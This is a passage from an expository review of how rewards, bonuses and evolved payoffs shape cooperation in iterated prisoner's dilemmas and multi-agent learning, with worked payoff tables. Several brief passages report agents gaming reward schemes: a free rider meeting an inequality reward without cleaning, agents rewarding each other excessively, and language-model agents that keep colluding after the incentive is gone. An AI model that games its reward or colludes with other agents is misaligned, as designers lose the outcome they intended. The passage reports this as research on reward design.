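This is a stag hunt. An agent no longer gains by refusing to help a constant helper, but it also doesn't gain by helping a constant defector, so a population of defectors is stable too. Once helpers are common, they don't need to be ready to retaliate, because the drop in the benefit already leaves defectors worse off.

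In the simulations described earlier, turn-taking made almost no difference to cooperation when payoffs were fixed and agents made no mistakes, but it usually reduced cooperation when the benefit depended on past behaviour. Sun and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to uncertainty and mistrust, which is hard to accept for agents that consist of eight fixed probabilities. They also argue, more convincingly, that some of the harm done by a defection may fall on the partner because the benefit can change between one agent's move and the next.

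Consistent with this explanation, cooperation was higher when the rule lowered the benefit immediately after the latest mover defected than when it treated the two agents' last moves alike. Under the first rule, a defector always reduces the value of the next help it could receive, whereas under the second it sometimes avoids that loss and is more likely to reduce the value of the help its partner receives next.

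### When payoffs evolve along with strategies

In these models, the researchers decided how benefits responded to behaviour. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2014), in *Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Games*, instead let payoffs evolve together with strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutations could change how much agents committed to cooperation, and a larger benefit came with a larger cost. Cooperation often collapsed, and in some cases the average payoff fell even as the potential reward for mutual cooperation rose.

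An invented schedule shows how this can happen. Suppose that an act costing c produces a benefit of 1.5 + 1.5c:

| Cost c | Benefit b | Each earns from mutual cooperation | c/b | Strategies that respond strongly enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 44% |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 9 | 15 | 6 | 0.60 | 16% |

The last column uses LaPorte and Nowak's formula, (1 − c/b)², for the share of reciprocating strategies that make cooperation worthwhile for a partner.

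Larger cooperative acts bring higher payoffs as long as most agents cooperate. But the cost grows by a larger factor than the benefit, so each increase raises what an agent saves by defecting relative to what its partner can withhold in return. Fewer strategies can then protect cooperation, and the population is more likely to drift to one that defectors can exploit, and nobody receives the larger reward once defectors take over.

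A designer who raises both c and b can cause the same problem. Moving from the first row to the second adds 1 point a round to mutual cooperation, but it also raises the required continuation probability δ from 1/3 to 1/2. At δ = 0.4, agents could sustain cooperation with the smaller acts but would do better to defect with the larger ones. Doubling both c and b would leave the threshold unchanged. The problem arises when larger acts bring diminishing returns, as when a full vampire bat gives away more of its meal.

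### Rewards inside the agent

A learning agent responds to an internal reward, which need not match the payoff that determines how many offspring it has. Evolution can therefore change what agents learn without changing the game. Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, simulated agents that inherited four internal rewards, one for each outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. An agent became more likely to repeat an action after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. Its reproductive success depended only on the game's payoffs.

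Two kinds of internal reward did well. One gave mutual cooperation a positive value and being exploited a negative one. Agents with these values could learn to cooperate with one another and to defect against a partner that never helped. They behaved much like tit-for-tat players, although they had no rule for copying a partner. The other, selfish kind gave positive values only to outcomes in which the agent defected.

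In games of 150 rounds, conditional cooperators could invade a selfish population because they learned to defect against selfish partners and sometimes cooperated with each other, but selfish values still prevailed about 15% to 20% of the time at every benefit-to-cost ratio. In games of only 10 rounds, selfish values were the most common because conditional cooperators did not have time to learn to stop helping selfish partners.

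The evolved values differed from the real payoffs. On average, agents valued mutual defection most, although it had the third-highest payoff. Dridi and Akçay explain that an agent with positive values for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a negative value for being exploited, will learn to defect against selfish partners, so selfish agents cannot displace it.

In further simulations, agents could also value their partner's payoff. This made them more helpful but did not make them reciprocate. When the benefit of helping was high enough relative to its cost, agents evolved to value outcomes in which both players did well. Mutual defection became rarer, and it became more common for one agent to help while the other refused, but mutual cooperation did not increase. Many of these agents had positive values for all four outcomes, so they could settle into any of them.

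### Evolved payoff tables and reward networks

Researchers in machine learning have also evolved rewards directly. An early paper, *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vassiliades and Christodoulou, 2010), evolved payoff tables for pairs of simple learning programs. Each program saw both players' last moves and its own payoff, and gradually learned which move worked better. The evolutionary algorithm could choose any payoffs between −50 and 50 that formed a prisoner's dilemma.

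| Payoffs | T | R | P | S | (T − R)/(T − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Evolved | 6.37 | 3.01 | −41.04 | −44.05 | 0.07 |

After 1,000 rounds, the programs were cooperating with each other in only about 12% of cases with Axelrod's payoffs, but almost always with the evolved payoffs.

The last column, the threshold at which tit-for-tat deters a constant defector, explains much of this result. The threshold falls from one half to less than a tenth in the evolved table. That table still poses a dilemma, but an agent gives up only about 3 points by cooperating and gains about 47 when its partner cooperates.

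The signs of the payoffs also mattered. When Vassiliades and Christodoulou limited the payoffs to a range of 5 points, the best payoff tables with values between −3 and 2 produced mutual cooperation about 77% of the time, while the best with values between 1 and 6 produced it about 59% of the time. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change which strategy is best, but it can change what a learner does. A positive payoff for mutual defection may make a program more likely to keep defecting.

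The experiment provides little evidence about whether evolution would find such payoffs unaided, because the researchers selected payoff tables for the mutual cooperation they produced. They also did not pair the learners with an opponent that always defects, so it is unclear whether the learners were reciprocating or had merely settled on cooperation.

In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved small neural networks that turned the recent rewards of each agent and the others in its group into an extra internal reward for that agent. Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grew only if somebody cleaned up waste, but cleaning earned no reward. In Harvest, apples grew back more slowly if agents picked too many nearby.

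When each agent had its own reward network and selection favoured agents that collected more apples, the networks made no difference in Cleanup and only a moderate difference in Harvest. A network that led its agent to clean for everyone else reduced the number of apples that agent collected, so the network was less likely to spread.

Wang and colleagues then gave all five agents in a game the same reward network, and selected these networks by the group's total reward. The networks that controlled the agents' actions were still selected by each agent's own reward. Groups now did about as well as agents designed by hand to dislike inequality. Agents with their own reward networks could do equally well, but only if the researchers grouped cooperative agents together.

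Selection among groups therefore sustained cooperation, as a partner's threat to withhold help does in reciprocity. In Cleanup, the evolved network mainly rewarded an agent when other agents received rewards, whether or not those agents had helped. Wang and colleagues suggest reciprocity as a mechanism for future study.

Their agents also knew exactly what rewards the others received. The more recent *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) removes this assumption by having each agent learn a model of its own rewards and use it to estimate everyone else's. The experiments include a control that rescales an agent's reward without using any information about others. This is useful because the signs and sizes of payoffs can change what agents learn even if they have no concern for anyone else.

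Another recent result shows agents satisfying a social reward in an unintended way. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compares several internal rewards for two agents in Cleanup. A dislike of inequality narrowed the gap between them mainly because the free rider left some apples for its partner, not because the pair cleaned more. Adding a reward for altruism led both agents to contribute and increased the number of apples they collected.

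Another weakness is that incentives tuned to one set of rewards may stop working when the rewards change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) addresses this by having agents adjust the incentives they give one another. Language models can now write reward functions too. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a system called Eureka, in which a model writes a reward program and revises it based on how agents trained with it perform. The model usually has to infer which incentive caused a failure, so that paper also gives it measurements of which actions the rewards favour and how they divide credit among agents.

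### Paying for help and paying for reciprocity

A designer who wants reciprocity could reward every act of help, reward only help that returns a favour, or reward early steps that might lead to reciprocity. These are easy to confuse because all three can increase cooperation. The table shows the effect of a 1.5-point bonus in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Each number is an agent's expected total against a partner that always defects.

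| Agent | No bonus | Bonus for every act of help | Bonus for returning help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | −10 | 5 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bonus for every act of help gets helping started among defectors, but it favours always-cooperate over tit-for-tat by a factor of ten, because tit-for-tat gives up the bonus whenever it retaliates. The bonus selects against reciprocity by making it worthwhile to help even partners who don't help in return.

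*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) deliberately takes this approach by adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own in proportion to their genetic similarity. In one example, two agents share three of their four genes, which turns their prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperating is always better. In the donation game above, helping such a partner would add 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25 points to an agent's reward, even if the partner never helped in return.

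If the designer rewards every act of help and later withdraws the bonus, the remaining population consists of unconditional helpers that any defector can exploit. In the closest evolutionary test, André and Nolfi's populations of Helpers stopped helping unrelated partners before they could become selective. Agents that do not evolve may respond differently, since language-model agents in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) could keep colluding after the incentive was gone.

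### Rewarding only returned help

A bonus for returning help does not have this effect, but it also doesn't benefit the first reciprocator, because its partners never help it. The bonus matters only when reciprocators meet. In the example, it reduces the share of tit-for-tat players needed to outperform constant defectors from 5.6% to 3.2% of the population, but no bonus of this kind can reduce that share to zero.

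The same limit applies to a penalty for exploiting a cooperator. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation*, considers a population of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, with payoffs of 8, 6, 4 and 2 and games of four rounds on average:

| Reduction in the payoff for exploiting a cooperator | Share of tit-for-tat needed to spread |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Half | 20% |
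| All of it | 14% |

These figures are better understood as the starting share that tit-for-tat needs, because a population at this point in the model is unstable and moves towards all tit-for-tat or all defection. Kangas instead reads them as the share of defectors that would remain. Each increase in the penalty has less effect than the one before, because defectors that meet only one another never incur it.

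A penalty on defectors, whoever they meet, can remove the barrier. In this example, a lone tit-for-tat player earns 14 points among defectors that earn 16, so a penalty of more than 2 points per game would let tit-for-tat spread from any starting share. But the designer would have to identify constant defectors correctly, because a penalty on every act of defection would also fall on tit-for-tat when it retaliates.

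Always-cooperate also earns the bonus for returned help, so the bonus does nothing to stop the drift towards unconditional helping. To favour selectivity, a schedule must also penalise helping partners that do not help back. The payoff an agent gives up when it helps already acts as this penalty if some defectors remain, as in the simulations where frequent mutation kept reciprocity going.

### Trading acts for the sake of the reward

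The bonus can also keep an exchange going after it has stopped being useful. In the earlier schedule, where each act is worth 80% of the one before but still costs 1 point, only the first five acts are worth giving. If each returned act earns the agent performing it an extra 0.5 points, continuing appears worthwhile through the ninth act. Not counting the bonus, each agent loses a total of 1.1 points over the sixth through ninth acts. With a bonus larger than 1 point, exchanging help would appear worthwhile forever, even if the help had become worthless.

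Something similar has happened with learning agents that can reward one another. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) reports that when agents considered the incentives they received in deciding which to give, they learned to reward each other excessively, regardless of what they observed. These incentives overwhelmed the task rewards, and performance fell significantly. The solution was to ignore received incentives when training the part of each agent that decides whom to reward.

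Although this test used learning agents exchanging payments, not evolving agents exchanging help that loses value, the cause is the same in both cases. The agents receive a reward for the exchange itself, while the designer wants what the exchange was supposed to produce. A designer can check for this mismatch by recording the benefits and costs of help separately from any bonus.

### Rewarding the first steps

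Neither kind of bonus solves the bootstrapping problem if agents have to learn the behaviour from scratch. A robot might first need a reward for approaching a stuck partner, then for waiting beside it, and later for doing so selectively. But if it gains a point each time it approaches and loses nothing by leaving, it can earn more by going back and forth than by freeing a partner.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent this for a single learning agent in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns a value to each situation, then adds reward when the agent moves to a higher-valued situation and subtracts reward when it moves to a lower-valued one. If approaching a partner adds a point, leaving subtracts a point, so a round trip adds nothing overall. With the appropriate adjustment for delayed rewards, these added rewards make the best long-run behaviour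 easier to find without changing which behaviour is best.

Babes and colleagues applied a related method to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2008. According to Vassiliades and Christodoulou, Babes's team set a learner's initial estimates to reflect a mutually beneficial strategy, which has the same effect as adding rewards of this kind during learning. The learners reached mutual cooperation sooner.

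This solution does not work for evolution. A learner can respond to each reward as it arrives, but selection acts on an agent's lifetime total, in which the rewards and penalties largely cancel. A robot that approached its partner and left without helping would have no more offspring than one that never approached. To help evolving agents through the early stages, the designer has to add rewards that change the lifetime total, then withdraw them without losing the behaviour.

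Gradually withdrawing an extra reward within a single population would test whether reciprocity can become common enough to support itself before selection removes it. André and Nolfi came close to running this test. They bred reciprocating robots using an extra reward that made it beneficial to be even slightly selective before any partner reciprocated. These robots later persisted without the reward, but in other populations, to which the researchers kept adding copies of them.
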